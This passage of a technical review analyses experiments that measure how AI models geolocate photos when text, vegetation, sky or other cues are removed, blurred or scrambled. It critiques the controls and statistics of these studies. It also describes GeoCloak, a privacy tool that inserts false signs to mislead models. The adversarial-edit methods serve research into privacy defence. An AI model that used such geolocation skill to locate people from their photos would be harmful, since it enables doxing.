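The median errors on street scenes exaggerate the effect of removing text. With text, the models named the right city for almost half of the photos, so the median guess was roughly at the edge of the right city. Without it, they named the right city for less than a quarter, so the median guess was in a different city. The fifty-fold increase in o3's median error therefore doesn't mean that each guess became fifty times worse. Without text, Gemini named fewer cities correctly than o3 but had a smaller median error, so which model did better depends on the measure.

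Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets to the kind of text in them. When a street could be anywhere in the world, the language of a sign narrows down the country, and a place name may give the city. In the US set, English wording doesn't help distinguish Ohio from Oregon, and much of the text consists of chain names. They also mention the many indoor photos, though Gemini labeled only 522 of the 2,929 photos as showing an interior.

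Part of the gap arises because the models had fewer correct answers to lose on the US photos, where they named the right city only about a quarter of the time even with text. The street losses are three to four times as large as the US losses in percentage points, but only about twice as large relative to starting accuracy.

The selection of street scenes could have inflated the dependence on text. The researchers kept only good-quality photos without glare or reflections, which cut the set from 8,568 photos to 6,178, and text is easier to read in sharp photos. This filter seems more important than the later removal of photos that had no signs or other clear cues, which excluded only 26 of the 6,178, too few to matter much. The prompt may also have increased the dependence on text, since it required every model to report on text and signage before giving a location.

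### An edit, or a comparison of different photos

Li, Yu and colleagues call the experiment a controlled text-masking ablation and say they detected signage, shop names and number plates. They do not name the detector or describe how they filled the masked areas. They report no comparison with matched random masks, no check for leftover text and no count of the photos used. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers vary from run to run, but give no results from repeated runs.

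It is not even certain that they edited any photos. They compared performance "on images with and without these cues", which could mean the same photos before and after masking, or photos that contain text and other photos that don't. The published numbers fit either reading fairly well. On the full street set o3 scored 42.0%, which lies between its 46.6% with text and its 24.0% without. If the researchers simply split the set, 42.0% is the weighted average of the two, and the share $p$ of photos with text follows from

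$$46.6\,p + 24.0\,(1-p) = 42.0,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.80$. The same calculation for Gemini, which scored 44.1% on the full set, gives 0.83. Both are plausible shares for street scenes. For the US photos the results are 0.69 and 0.77, and rounding cannot explain that difference, so a single fixed split does not fit exactly. Masking fits too, as long as the photos without any text were harder to begin with.

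Photos without text often show emptier places, which are harder to locate for other reasons. If the researchers split the set into photos with and without text, the 22.6-point drop for o3 includes that extra difficulty, and the missing text may account for much less than 22.6 points.

*Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) studies how models read, not geolocation, but it gives an example of better controls. The researchers widened each text box by 10% before filling it, checked 50 of the edited images by eye, and repeated the analysis with two inpainting models and a blur, with similar results. They also filled random boxes that matched the text boxes in number, area and proportions. From each kind of edit, they derived a pattern in the model's internal activity. Suppressing the pattern from the random boxes changed reading performance by only 0.1 points, so damage from the fill could not explain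 their main result.

### When the model already knows the country

Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, edited photos from KoreaGEO, their benchmark of 1,080 Street View images from South Korea. The images are spread evenly over nine types of place and four groups of towns. The groups are based on population density and economic output, and consist of Seoul, its satellite cities, other large cities, and smaller towns and counties. In 120 photos of commercial and recreational places, such as shopping streets and markets, they obscured the key text by hand to imitate what an ordinary person might do before posting a photo.

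The table gives the percentage of photos that each model placed within a given distance, before and after the edit.

| Model | 1 km | 20 km | 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.7 → 15.8 | 42.5 → 40.8 | 67.5 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.3 → 17.5 | 49.2 → 44.2 | 77.5 → 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.3 → 9.2 | 43.3 → 35.8 | 67.5 → 60.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.3 → 10.8 | 37.5 → 32.5 | 68.3 → 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3 → 4.2 | 40.0 → 30.8 | 68.3 → 45.8 |
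| GPT-4o mini | 3.3 → 3.3 | 38.3 → 23.3 | 70.8 → 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 4.2 → 2.5 | 35.0 → 21.7 | 69.2 → 42.5 |

The seven models together placed only nine photos within 100 metres before the text was removed, so the count could not fall by much. After the removal, they placed three.

Removing readable text lowered accuracy, averaged over the seven models, by 2.7 points at 1 km, 8.1 at 20 km and 14.2 at 100 km. These losses were 23%, 20% and 20% of the original accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely strongly on text for fine-grained localisation, with the clearest losses at 100 metres and 1 km. The averages only partly support this, because text apparently mattered about as much for finding the right part of the country as for finding the right neighbourhood.

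With 120 photos, each one accounts for 0.83 percentage points, so o3's loss at 100 km amounts to two photos and could easily be chance. Gemini's loss amounts to six photos. The exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.03 if six answers turned wrong and none turned right, but about 0.07 if seven turned wrong and one turned right. GPT-4.1 nano went from 83 correct answers to 51, which is significant regardless of how the individual answers changed.

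GPT-4.1 nano's score after the edit, 42.5% within 100 km, is also lower than it would have got by answering "Seoul" every time. Half of the photos come from Seoul and its satellite cities, nearly all of which lie well within 100 km of the capital, so that answer would be right for about half of the photos. Losing useful text shouldn't make a model worse than such a simple guess. The obscured patches may have misled it, or some of its answers may have contained no usable coordinates. A matched random mask and a count of refusals would help to tell which, but Wang and colleagues report neither.

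The experiment also tests a narrower kind of text than IMAGEO-Bench does. The prompt told the models that the photos were from South Korea, and Google had already blurred the number plates, so neither the Korean alphabet nor the format of a plate could help identify the country. The remaining useful text was mostly names of places and businesses, and details such as regional phone codes. The researchers hid only the key text, so o3 may also have read something they left visible. Its loss here could therefore be small even if it depends heavily on text in photos from all over the world.

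### The parts of a text cue

Some sample answers from IMAGEO-Bench illustrate that a single sign can contain several clues. For a street in Jakarta, Gemini cited a warning in Indonesian, the name of the city's Transjakarta bus system, and a number plate starting with B, the code for the Jakarta area. For a motorway near Seattle, it cited the exit names as well as the white-on-green colouring, the typeface of American highway signs and the distances in miles. For Riga, it cited the Latvian word for "facades". For the German town of Hildesheim, o3 mentioned no place name. It cited a board with an EU flag and the shapes and colours of the road signs, and wrongly chose Potsdam, another German city. These explanations show which clues were available, but not necessarily which ones the models used.

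Different ways of hiding text remove different clues. Inpainting only the letters on a motorway sign leaves the green board, which still suggests an American highway, while a rectangular patch over the whole sign hides the board too. Two experiments that both remove text can therefore measure different things.

More selective edits could separate the parts:

- Place name: replace "Rue de Rivoli" with an ordinary French phrase such as "Sortie de secours" (emergency exit).
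- Language: translate that phrase into Spanish, which keeps the alphabet.
- Script: write the same Serbian words in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic ones.
- Typeface: set the same words in a font that the country's signs do not use.
- Sign colour and shape: remove the letters, then recolour or reshape the empty board.
- Plate format: keep the characters on a number plate but change its proportions, colours or spacing.

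Each of these needs its own version of the no-op edit, in which the editor redraws the sign with its original words.

### Replacing text instead of removing it

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-Bench*, carried out some of these edits on 5,111 photos and tested 20 models. The photos come from two collections of web pictures and from Google and Baidu street views. A language model picked up to three informative pieces of text in each photo and wrote replacements for them. An image editor then produced four versions of the photo, and the researchers scored each guess at a distance of $d$ kilometres from the truth as

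$$s = 100\,e^{-0.005d}.$$

A guess 138 km away scores 50, and one 1,000 km away scores less than 1. The averages over all 20 models were:

| Version of the photo | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.1 |
| Selected text removed | 37.7 |
| Replaced with text that fits the region or language | 44.4 |
| Replaced with unrelated text in another language or script | 30.7 |
| Replaced with the name of a place on another continent | 29.9 |

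Every model scored lower without the selected text, by an average of 9.4 points, or 20%. Replacing it with fitting text recovered about 70% of that loss. At this scale, much of the value of text seems to come from the region or language it suggests rather than the exact name. The score is too coarse to show what an exact name adds within a city, since a guess 10 km off still gets 95 points. The language model also usually had the photo's location, so a fitting replacement could reveal more than the original did. On the Chinese street views, Grok 4 scored 17.1 with the original text and 26.9 with the fitting text.

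Unrelated text did almost as much harm as a false place name, although it pointed to no particular place, which suggests that language and script alone can mislead a model. False names also drew some guesses toward the places they named. Gemini 2.5 Flash's guess for one photo was only 41 km off with the text removed, but moved to Paris when the editor changed "Lonsdale St" to "Rue de Rivoli". Where the researchers could find coordinates for the false location, between 6.5% and 20.1% of guesses were within 50 km of it, depending on the model.

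Li, Liu and colleagues also sorted the photos by how much their original text reveals about location. Removing text that could appear almost anywhere, such as global brands and generic warnings, lowered scores by 4.2 points. Removing text that indicates a language or cultural region lowered them by 8.9 points, and removing street names, addresses and other specific text lowered them by 14.3. This order is expected, but each group contains different photos. Those with specific text still had the highest scores after the edit, so they were probably easier in other ways too. The 4.2-point drop for generic text may partly be damage from the edit, because the editor resized the photos to about one megapixel while the originals were not resized.

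The 20% loss probably understates the value of all the text in a photo. The language model was told to skip number plates, and any text beyond the three selected pieces stayed in the photo. People checked the quality of 120 edited images, but all of these had replacement text, so the check could not show how often removal had failed. Leftover text may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 22% of its score here, compared with 57% of its correct cities on the street scenes in IMAGEO-Bench.

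Removing text lowered the average score by 12% on Google street views from around the world and by 27% on Baidu street views from China. This suggests that text doesn't necessarily matter less when all the photos come from one country. However, the Baidu photos may be unusually rich in text, because the researchers kept whichever of four views of each spot contained the most.

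## Removing vegetation, sky, vehicles and text from street views of one city

When all the photos come from one city, the language on signs and the style of number plates no longer help much. To study what CLIP uses in that situation, Lee and colleagues removed four cue categories from street views of Greater Los Angeles, one at a time, and then ran further tests that degraded or rearranged the whole picture. Their study allows the categories to be compared, which the text experiments on chat models did not because they covered only text.

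### The photos and the models

The photos come from Google Street View, mostly from early 2026, and show eight areas: Downtown Los Angeles, Pasadena, Beverly Hills, Santa Monica, Hollywood, Long Beach, Venice Beach and Koreatown. Google supplied four photos from each spot, one for each compass direction. Lee and colleagues thinned the original 28,520 photos to 9,085 so that every area had about 194 per square kilometre, the density in Koreatown, the most thinly covered area. Larger areas still have more photos. The researchers used 6,359 photos for training, 1,363 to choose the best version of each model, and 1,363 for testing.

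CLIP's image encoder turns a photo into a list of numbers, which CLIP compares with the lists for the eight sentences naming the areas. Lee and colleagues tested six versions, three with the encoder left unchanged ("frozen") and three with it adapted to the Los Angeles photos.

| Version | What the training changes | Accuracy | Mean distance to centre of chosen area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 39.03% | 12.30 km |
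| Frozen, text scores | Scale and offset of the eight scores | 41.45% | 12.25 km |
| Frozen, new classifier | A simple classifier on top of the encoder | 38.52% | 11.22 km |
| Partial update | The encoder's last block and a classifier | 75.94% | 5.08 km |
| LoRA | Small additions inside the encoder | 78.36% | 4.21 km |
| Full fine-tuning | The whole encoder and a classifier | 82.10% | 3.86 km |

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

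$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. Lee and colleagues set $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 16$. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, this means training about 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Adapting the encoder roughly doubled accuracy, while training only what comes after it barely changed it. For larger regions, the frozen encoder can be good enough. *GeoSEAN* (2026) trained a small neural network on frozen CLIP features and named the right country for 85.91% of photos from 11 countries in Southeast Asia. That network can pick up more complicated patterns than the simple classifier in the Los Angeles study, so the two results don't prove that CLIP's original features lack information about neighbourhoods. Lee and colleagues make the same reservation. The gains from adaptation ranged from 6.67 points in Venice Beach to 60.56 in Hollywood.

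When Lee and colleagues replaced the area names given to zero-shot CLIP with descriptions of each area's architecture, vegetation and streetscape, accuracy fell only from 39.03% to 36.24%. When they swapped the descriptions between areas, it fell to 11.15%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. So CLIP could match photos to descriptions of this kind, but the test didn't separate the effect of describing the buildings from that of describing the trees.

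### What happened when a category disappeared

For each category, the software masks the pixels that a detector finds, fills them in with Telea inpainting, and gives the resulting image to the same model. It then repeats this with a random mask of equal size.

Lee and colleagues report these switch rates for the LoRA model. The last two columns follow from the published rates.

| Removed category | Switch rate | Photos with a new answer | Share of accuracy kept |
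|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 7.92% | 108 | at least 90% |
| Sky | 5.65% | 77 | at least 93% |
| Vehicles | 1.91% | 26 | at least 98% |
| Text | 1.83% | 25 | at least 98% |

The last column relies on the fact that the accuracy drop cannot exceed the switch rate, because a right answer has to change to become wrong. Removing vegetation therefore lowered the model's accuracy of 78.36% by at most 7.92 points. Lee and colleagues call vegetation and sky "influential", which is fair compared with the other two categories, but the model still located most photos correctly when either one was removed.

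Vehicles and text differ by a single photo. The gap between vegetation and sky, 108 photos to 77, is harder to attribute to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where no photo changed under both removals, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3 times in 100. However, this calculation treats the photos as independent, and many of them come from the same spots.

Removing any area of that size would probably have changed some of the 108 answers. Lee and colleagues describe their random masks only as a reference for the effect of removing area, and they show the results in a chart without giving figures in the text. The switch rates above are not adjusted for the damage done by the edit.

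### Why the order is not a ranking of importance

Vegetation and sky fill much more of a typical street view than text does. Suppose vegetation covers 20% of the average photo and text covers 0.5% (these figures are invented). For each percent of the picture removed, removing vegetation would then change 0.4 answers per hundred photos and removing text would change 3.7, making text nine times as influential by that measure. Dividing by area isn't a fair correction either, because the harm done by inpainting need not grow in proportion to the area filled.

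The rates also depend on how many photos contain the cue. Lee and colleagues calculate them over all 1,363 test photos, including those in which the detector found nothing. Those photos are left unedited, so CLIP's answer doesn't change. If the detector had found text in only a quarter of the photos, the 25 changed answers would be about 7% of the edited photos, nearly the same as vegetation's rate over the whole set.

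The software also finds and replaces some of the four categories better than others. A rectangle around a car, for example, includes some of the street behind it. Much of the text is unreadable at CLIP's low resolution even before removal, so the low rate for text is not evidence that a chat model reading the full-size photo would do equally well without the text.

Sky is the hardest of the four to interpret. When Telea inpainting fills it, the colours of roofs and treetops smear upwards and the skyline blurs. Some of the 77 changed answers may be due to the lost outline of the buildings, while others may have more to do with the weather than with geography. If Google's car drove through Santa Monica on a hazy morning, the haze would help the model recognise other photos from the same drive, but not photos of the city from another day.

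Before the experiment, Lee and colleagues used an analysis of variance to check whether the areas differ in how much of the picture each category covers. The $F$ statistic compares the variation between areas with the variation within them. All four categories differed, with the largest values for vegetation ($F = 35.04$) and sky ($F = 10.93$). They took these differences as a reason to test the cues, but the differences also make the results harder to interpret. The edits do the most damage to photos from the leafiest areas, and a large smear where the trees were still suggests that the photo came from one of those areas.

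Lee and colleagues say they did not rank the cues because mask area and segmentation quality differed between them. A better comparison would use only photos that contain all four categories and remove patches of equal size from each category. It would also subtract the effect of removing a random patch of the same shape.

### Outlines, blur and scrambled photos

The other tests alter the whole photo rather than removing a single object. One uses Canny edge detection to reduce the photo to lines where the brightness changes sharply, removing colour and texture. Another applies a strong blur, which removes fine detail but keeps colour and the scene's rough layout.

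| Input | Model | Accuracy | Retention | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Zero-shot | 21.5% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Edges | LoRA | 32.1% | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Edges | Full fine-tuning | 38.3% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Blur | Zero-shot | 22.1% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Blur | LoRA | 42.0% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Blur | Full fine-tuning | 45.2% | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The adapted models got more edge images right than zero-shot CLIP did, but kept a smaller fraction of their original accuracy. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on edge images from 21.5% to 38.3%, but lowered the fraction kept from 0.55 to 0.47. Lee and colleagues conclude that adaptation didn't make coarse structure sufficient by itself. The adapted models did better on edge images because their original accuracy was higher.

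That comparison favours the weaker model, because lucky guesses raise its retention. The last column of the table corrects for chance by subtracting 12.5 points from the accuracy before and after the edit. The three models then have similar retention on edges. On blurred photos, the adapted models retain more of their accuracy than zero-shot CLIP, the opposite of the uncorrected result. The correction is only approximate, since a model that always named the largest area might score above 12.5%. Still, the corrected figures give little support to the idea that adaptation made CLIP proportionally more fragile.

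Neither edge images nor blurred images isolate layout, because edge images still contain the outlines of letters, cars, windows and leaves, and blurred images still show whether a street is green or grey.

Scrambling, by contrast, cuts the photo into square blocks and shuffles them, which keeps each block intact but destroys their arrangement. The table gives the switch rates for three block sizes.

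| Model | 16-pixel blocks | 32-pixel blocks | 64-pixel blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 12.40% | 8.73% | 5.28% |
| Frozen, text scores | 14.60% | 9.24% | 6.46% |
| Frozen, new classifier | 10.79% | 7.92% | 4.92% |
| Partial update | 45.56% | 41.31% | 36.10% |
| LoRA | 43.21% | 30.45% | 22.74% |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.92% | 28.69% | 17.24% |

At every block size, the adapted models changed their answers more than two and a half times as often as any frozen version. For LoRA, even the largest blocks, which can keep a whole car or much of a tree intact, changed almost three times as many answers as removing vegetation did. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the adapted model depends more on how the parts of a street fit together than on any of the four kinds of object.

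However, scrambling also damages the parts. The version of CLIP in this study divides a photo into tokens of 14 by 14 pixels, which don't line up with the 16-pixel blocks. If the software shuffles the photo after shrinking it to 224 by 224 pixels, 240 of the 256 tokens contain pixels from more than one block, with hard edges between them that the model would not have seen in training. Blocks of 14 or 28 pixels would have kept every token whole and tested layout more cleanly.

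As a control, Lee and colleagues scrambled 2,000 pictures from Caltech101, a collection of photos of single objects, and asked zero-shot CLIP to name the object. Accuracy fell from 89.65% to 33.90% with 16-pixel blocks, 61.40% with 32-pixel blocks and 78.60% with 64-pixel blocks. Naming an object requires no knowledge of places, so a large drop in accuracy after scrambling does not by itself indicate that a model uses the geography of a street layout.

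Scrambling images in 16-pixel blocks lowered zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on Caltech101 by 55.75 points, so at least 55.75% of its answers must have changed. On the Los Angeles photos, the same block size changed only 12.40% of its answers. Zero-shot CLIP may choose the same one or two areas for most street views, scrambled or not. That would explain its low switch rate, and the contrast with the adapted models would then overstate how much adaptation increased their use of layout. Counting how often each model chose each area would help to test this explanation.

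LoRA's accuracy fell by 46 points on edge images, which lack colour and texture, so at least 46% of its answers changed, slightly more than under the finest scrambling. Losing colour and texture does about as much harm as scrambling the layout, though adaptation may well have made layout more important, as Lee and colleagues argue.

### Test photos from familiar spots

Lee and colleagues divided the photos at random within each area, without keeping the four views of a spot together. As a result, 755 of the 1,363 test photos (55.39%) share their coordinates with a training photo, and 1,086 (79.68%) lie within 50 metres of one. They acknowledge that the test measures recognition of known places from new angles and can't rule out memorisation.

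This affects the cue removals too. A model that has seen a corner house from the south may recognise it from the east, even with the trees removed. Vegetation might matter more on streets the model has never seen, or it might matter less, because the model may also remember the foliage at a familiar spot. The accuracy drops for the 277 test photos more than 50 metres from any training photo would be more informative, although 50 metres is still a short distance and the sample would be small.

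A model trained on photos taken at the same moment can learn incidental details. *NetVLAD* (2015), a study of matching street views of the same place, found that its network learned to recognise parked cars when all the pictures of a place came from one visit. Adding pictures from different years raised the share of correct first matches from 38.7% to 68.5%. The four Los Angeles views face different ways, so the same car would rarely appear in two of them, but the views can share light, haze and road surface.

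Lee and colleagues list other limits. They trained each model from a single random seed and report no significance tests or confidence intervals for the comparisons between models, so differences as small as the one between LoRA and full fine-tuning might change with another training run. They also studied only one metropolitan area, used only one kind of fill, and did not compare the models with human players.

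### Missing tests of road markings and buildings

Lee and colleagues did not remove roads or buildings because they wanted to avoid distorting the scene. No published experiment appears to have removed only the road markings, or only the buildings, from a set of photos and measured the loss in a geolocation model's accuracy. This is a serious gap because human experts rely on both. In a single similar example, Xu and colleagues removed a shop façade from a photo of Columbus, Ohio, and the model still named Columbus.

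Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SVIA*, removed roads, buildings, people, vehicles and traffic signs from driving footage to make it anonymous. They trained a classifier to recognise the city in pictures from Cityscapes, a set of about 5,000 street views from 50 cities, and it was right 99.25% of the time. Replacing all five categories with generated content cut its accuracy to 29.56%. Grey masks cut it to 18.84%, and blurring cut it to 73.91%. A tool that disguises only faces made no difference.

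The drop of about 70 points is far larger than any in the Los Angeles removals, but it is impossible to tell how much of it comes from buildings. The five categories together cover most of a typical street scene, and Liu and colleagues did not test matched random masks for comparison. Their tool also runs the edited picture through another image generator to smooth the seams, which can alter sky and trees that were meant to stay the same. Still, random guessing among 50 cities would be right only 2% of the time, so even the edited pictures contained a good deal of information about the city.

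Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, did include a random control. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier to tell photos of France, India and Japan apart, with 87.42% accuracy on test photos. An attribution method then marked the pixels that most influenced each answer, and a segmentation model divided them into object-like pieces, such as cars, walls, street signs and road markings. Hiding these pieces lowered accuracy more than hiding random rectangles of similar coverage, and keeping only the pieces preserved more accuracy than keeping only random rectangles.

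That result is a useful check on the attribution method, but it is unsurprising that the pieces mattered, since the researchers chose them for their influence on the same classifier. They also did not label the pieces, so the effect of road markings can't be separated from that of cars and walls. Adding labels seems feasible, because one of their segmentation models searches for about 200 concepts from a GeoGuessr guidebook. Grouping the hidden pieces by concept would give a separate accuracy drop for road markings.

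### Earlier occlusion tests and heat maps

Researchers covered parts of street photos long before chat models could locate them. *NetVLAD* moved a grey square of 100 by 100 pixels across views of Pittsburgh and recorded how much the network's numerical description of the photo changed. The network trained to match places responded to façades and skylines and ignored cars and people. Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016), in *PlaNet*, also slid a grey box over photos and mapped their worldwide model's confidence in the true location. In a Norwegian scene, confidence depended most on the snowy mountains, and in a photo of Shanghai it rose when the box covered the palm trees, which are uncommon there. These experiments were illustrations and gave no accuracy figures for each cue category. Later studies tried to get such figures without hiding anything. Shi, Khademi and van Gemert (2019), in *Deep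 Visual City Recognition Visualization*, overlaid heat maps on labelled objects and found that skyscrapers and ground stood out for Pittsburgh, and signboards and fences for Tokyo. Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2021), in *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation*, extended the idea to photos taken worldwide.

Unlike the Los Angeles switch rates, Theiner and colleagues' score corrects for area. They take the 1,000 pixels that most influence an answer, find the share that lies on a given kind of object, and divide it by the share of the photo that the object covers. A score of 1 means the object has as many influential pixels as its size would predict. Among photos the model located to within 25 km, the median scores were 1.51 for towers, 1.29 for sky, 1.13 for buildings, 0.21 for cars, 0.11 for grass and 0.07 for roads.

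Sky scores high partly because of its edges. Theiner and colleagues suspected that the influential pixels lay where mountains and buildings meet the sky. When they widened each region by three pixels, the score rose by 0.44 for mountains and 0.34 for towers. This fits the suspicion that removing the sky in Los Angeles also removed useful skylines.

The heat maps differ on roads. In those of Liu and colleagues, roads and buildings were the main signs of a city. Haas and colleagues show two examples, from Canada and New Zealand, in which their CLIP-based model attends to road markings as well as to vegetation, utility posts and signs. The choice of photos may explain much of the difference, since Theiner and colleagues used ordinary Flickr pictures, while the other two studies used street views, where the road fills the foreground. A median also doesn't show what happens in a minority of photos,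 so roads could score close to zero even if painted lines decided the answer in one photo out of ten.

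## Removing, replacing or adding the cue a model points to

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the kind of cue to edit in advance. GeoCloak, a privacy tool that Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, instead edits a cue that o3 has listed in the photo. It makes three versions: one without the cue, one with something else in its place, and one with a new, misleading cue. The researchers scored each version separately and also tried covering the same cue with a white patch or blurring it, so their tests also serve as a cue-removal experiment.

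Adding a plaque with the name of the Cuban writer José Martí to the photo of Columbus, Ohio, changed the model's answer to Coral Gables, Florida. Removing a shop façade from the same photo had not changed the answer.

### Five edits of the same cue

The main test used 172 of DoxBench's 500 photos, which Luo, Lu and colleagues took in California to imitate social media posts (*Doxing via the Lens*, 2025). The table shows the percentage of photos for which o3 named the right place.

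| Edit | Country | State | City | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.70 | 72.41 | 28.64 | 13.37 |
| White patch | 95.52 | 66.96 | 25.41 | 9.82 |
| Blur | 93.15 | 64.11 | 23.96 | 10.12 |
| Inpainted removal | 95.56 | 68.45 | 22.13 | 11.86 |
| Replacement | 75.86 | 46.57 | 15.39 | 9.25 |
| Addition | 71.42 | 42.67 | 13.24 | 4.86 |

Hiding the cue lowered city-level accuracy by 3 to 7 points, while replacing it or adding a false one lowered it by 13 to 15. The gap was wider at country level, where inpainted removal reduced accuracy by 2 points and addition reduced it by 26. All the photos come from California, so the right country is always the United States. Almost anything in an American street can support that answer, so the model doesn't need any single cue to reach it, but a false cue can still lead it to a different country.

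The small drops are hard to trust. If the blur's unexplained σ of 0.1 is in pixels, the blur changed almost nothing, and the 4.7-point drop is just variation between runs. Variation that large would exceed the drop from the white patch. If σ is instead a fraction of the masked region's width, the blur was heavy enough to make most signs unreadable, and its result is consistent with those of the other two ways of hiding the cue.

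Another result suggests a lot of random variation. Adding visible noise to the whole photo raised o3's city accuracy from 28.64% to 32.57%. The noise strength of 0.1 makes sense as a tenth of the brightness range. Noise is unlikely to help locate a photo, so changes of about four points probably occur by chance.

The sample size leads to the same conclusion. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ photos is

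$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

which is 3.4 points for the unedited photos. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 22% to 35%, and the results for the patch, the blur and the inpainted removal all lie inside it.

Using the same photos in every condition makes the comparison more precise than that, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many answers changed in each direction. The white patch reduced the number of correct answers by about six. The p-value from an exact McNemar test would be 0.03 if six answers turned wrong and none turned right, but 0.11 if eight turned wrong and two turned right.

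With the cue replaced, the model got about 23 fewer photos right. Even in the least favourable case, where all 49 right answers turned wrong and 26 wrong ones turned right, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1 time in 100, so the harm from false cues is real. It is unclear whether adding a false cue does more harm than replacing a real one, because the two results differ by only about four photos.

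The percentages also don't fit the stated 172 photos, because none of the six city figures corresponds to a whole number of photos. For example, 28.64% would be 49.3 photos. Xu and colleagues tested seven other models, and for six of them the city scores fit 175 photos before editing and 170 after the full procedure, so a few photos probably dropped out. Losing five could change a score like o3's by about two points, which is small compared with the effect of replacement but more than half the effect of the white patch.

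The white patch harmed o3's performance no more than inpainting did, so o3 shows no sign of the severe effect that blank patches had on ResNet-50 in Jain and colleagues' study. This is reassuring for other cue-removal studies, but most of the patches here were small, and larger ones might do more harm.

### Why a false cue does more than a missing one

Suppose the model's answer depends on how much stronger the evidence is for the right city than for its strongest rival. Let $S$ be the lead that the rest of the photo gives the right city, $w$ the extra lead from the cue in question, and $v$ the support that a false cue gives the rival. The model picks the right city if its net lead is above zero.

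| Version | Total | With $S=2$, $w=3$, $v=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $S+w$ | 5 |
| Cue removed | $S$ | 2 |
| Cue replaced by a false one | $S-v$ | −2 |
| False cue added | $S+w-v$ | 1 |

Removing a cue can only take away the evidence it provided, while a false cue adds new evidence that can outweigh all the rest if it is strong enough.

This is also why replacement is a poor measure of reliance on the original cue. If $w$ were zero, meaning the model made no use of that cue, replacement would still give −2 because the new cue is strong enough to change the answer.

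Comparing replacement with removal, rather than with the original photo, separates the effect of the new content from the effect of losing the original cue. In Xu and colleagues' test, removing the cue caused a drop of 6.5 points and replacing it caused a further 6.7-point drop, so only about half of the total drop from replacement can reflect the loss of the original cue. The proportions are similar in the far larger test by Li, Liu and colleagues, where removing text caused a drop of 9.4 points and false place names caused a further 7.8-point drop.

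Adding a false cue should never do more harm than replacing the original cue with the same false one, because the original is still there to support the right answer. In Xu and colleagues' test, however, addition did slightly more harm than replacement. This may be chance. It could also be because the tool uses the same mask for all three edits, so the image generator may have painted the "added" cue over the original. Another possible reason is that the tool's instructions allow a replacement to be just less informative than the original, whereas every added cue is meant to mislead.

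A cleaner test would add the same false sign to an empty wall in two versions of the photo, one with the original sign visible and one with it removed. The difference in accuracy would show how much the original sign reduced the false sign's effect on the model.

Li, Liu and colleagues measured persuasion more directly, by checking whether guesses moved towards the false place. They could find coordinates for that place for 1,732 of their photos. Compared with the version without text, guesses moved closer to the false place on average for all 20 models, by between 343 and 1,926 km depending on the model. But only 44.5% to 60.6% of each model's guesses moved closer, and much of the average comes from a limited number of very large jumps.

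Models also often fail to detect the contradiction. When Li, Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the text with the rest of the scene, it reported a conflict in 14.2% of the photos with false names. A prompt with a warning about misleading text raised this to 49.0%, but the model's location score did not improve.

### How the tool chooses a cue

The tool's ranking score, which favours small cues, is

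$$0.8\,(1-a) + 0.2\,r,$$

where $a$ is the share of the photo that the cue covers and $r$ is o3's own estimate, from 0 to 1, of how relevant the cue is. A shop façade that covers a quarter of the photo and has the highest possible relevance scores 0.80. A sticker that covers 1% and has a relevance of 0.05 scores 0.802 and wins.

Xu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the cue, each followed by the full procedure, which keeps whichever edit moves o3's guess furthest.

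| Cue edited | Country accuracy | City accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked | 96.51% | 20.63% |
| Random | 87.32% | 16.31% |
| Top-ranked | 72.18% | 9.35% |

The ranking depends too little on o3's estimates to show that o3 can identify the cues it relies on. Top-ranked cues are small, and many small cues are signs, logos or number plates, which an image generator can easily change to indicate a different place. A row of houses is much harder to change in this way. The comparison may therefore show mostly which cues are easy to falsify. The size of the edited area is an unlikely explanation for the result, since the smaller edits did more harm.

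Testing whether o3 can identify the cues it needs would require ranking the cues by relevance alone, then removing them without replacing any or adding new ones. Xu and colleagues report no such test.

Keeping the most effective of three edits also makes the full procedure look stronger than any single edit. City accuracy was 13.24% when the tool always used the addition and 9.35% when it chose among the three. Some of that difference could be due to chance. If o3 named a different city on one in five repeat runs of an unchanged photo, three runs would include at least one change 49% of the time ($1-0.8^3$). Scoring the same answers used to choose the edit would count this variation as an effect of the edit. Xu and colleagues describe the final evaluation as separate, but don't make clear whether it used new answers from o3.

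### Models that took no part in the editing

Seven models that had not been used to choose the cues or the edits were also tested on the same edited photos. The table shows accuracy before and after the full procedure.

| Model | Country | City | Share of correct cities lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (used for editing) | 97.70 → 72.18% | 28.64 → 9.35% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 98.84 → 83.43% | 32.16 → 9.46% | 71% |
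| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.85 → 65.68% | 44.57 → 11.76% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.08 → 39.05% | 21.14 → 5.29% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.85 → 14.20% | 15.43 → 2.94% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.93 → 49.70% | 16.57 → 2.94% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 81.60 → 46.74% | 14.86 → 1.76% | 88% |
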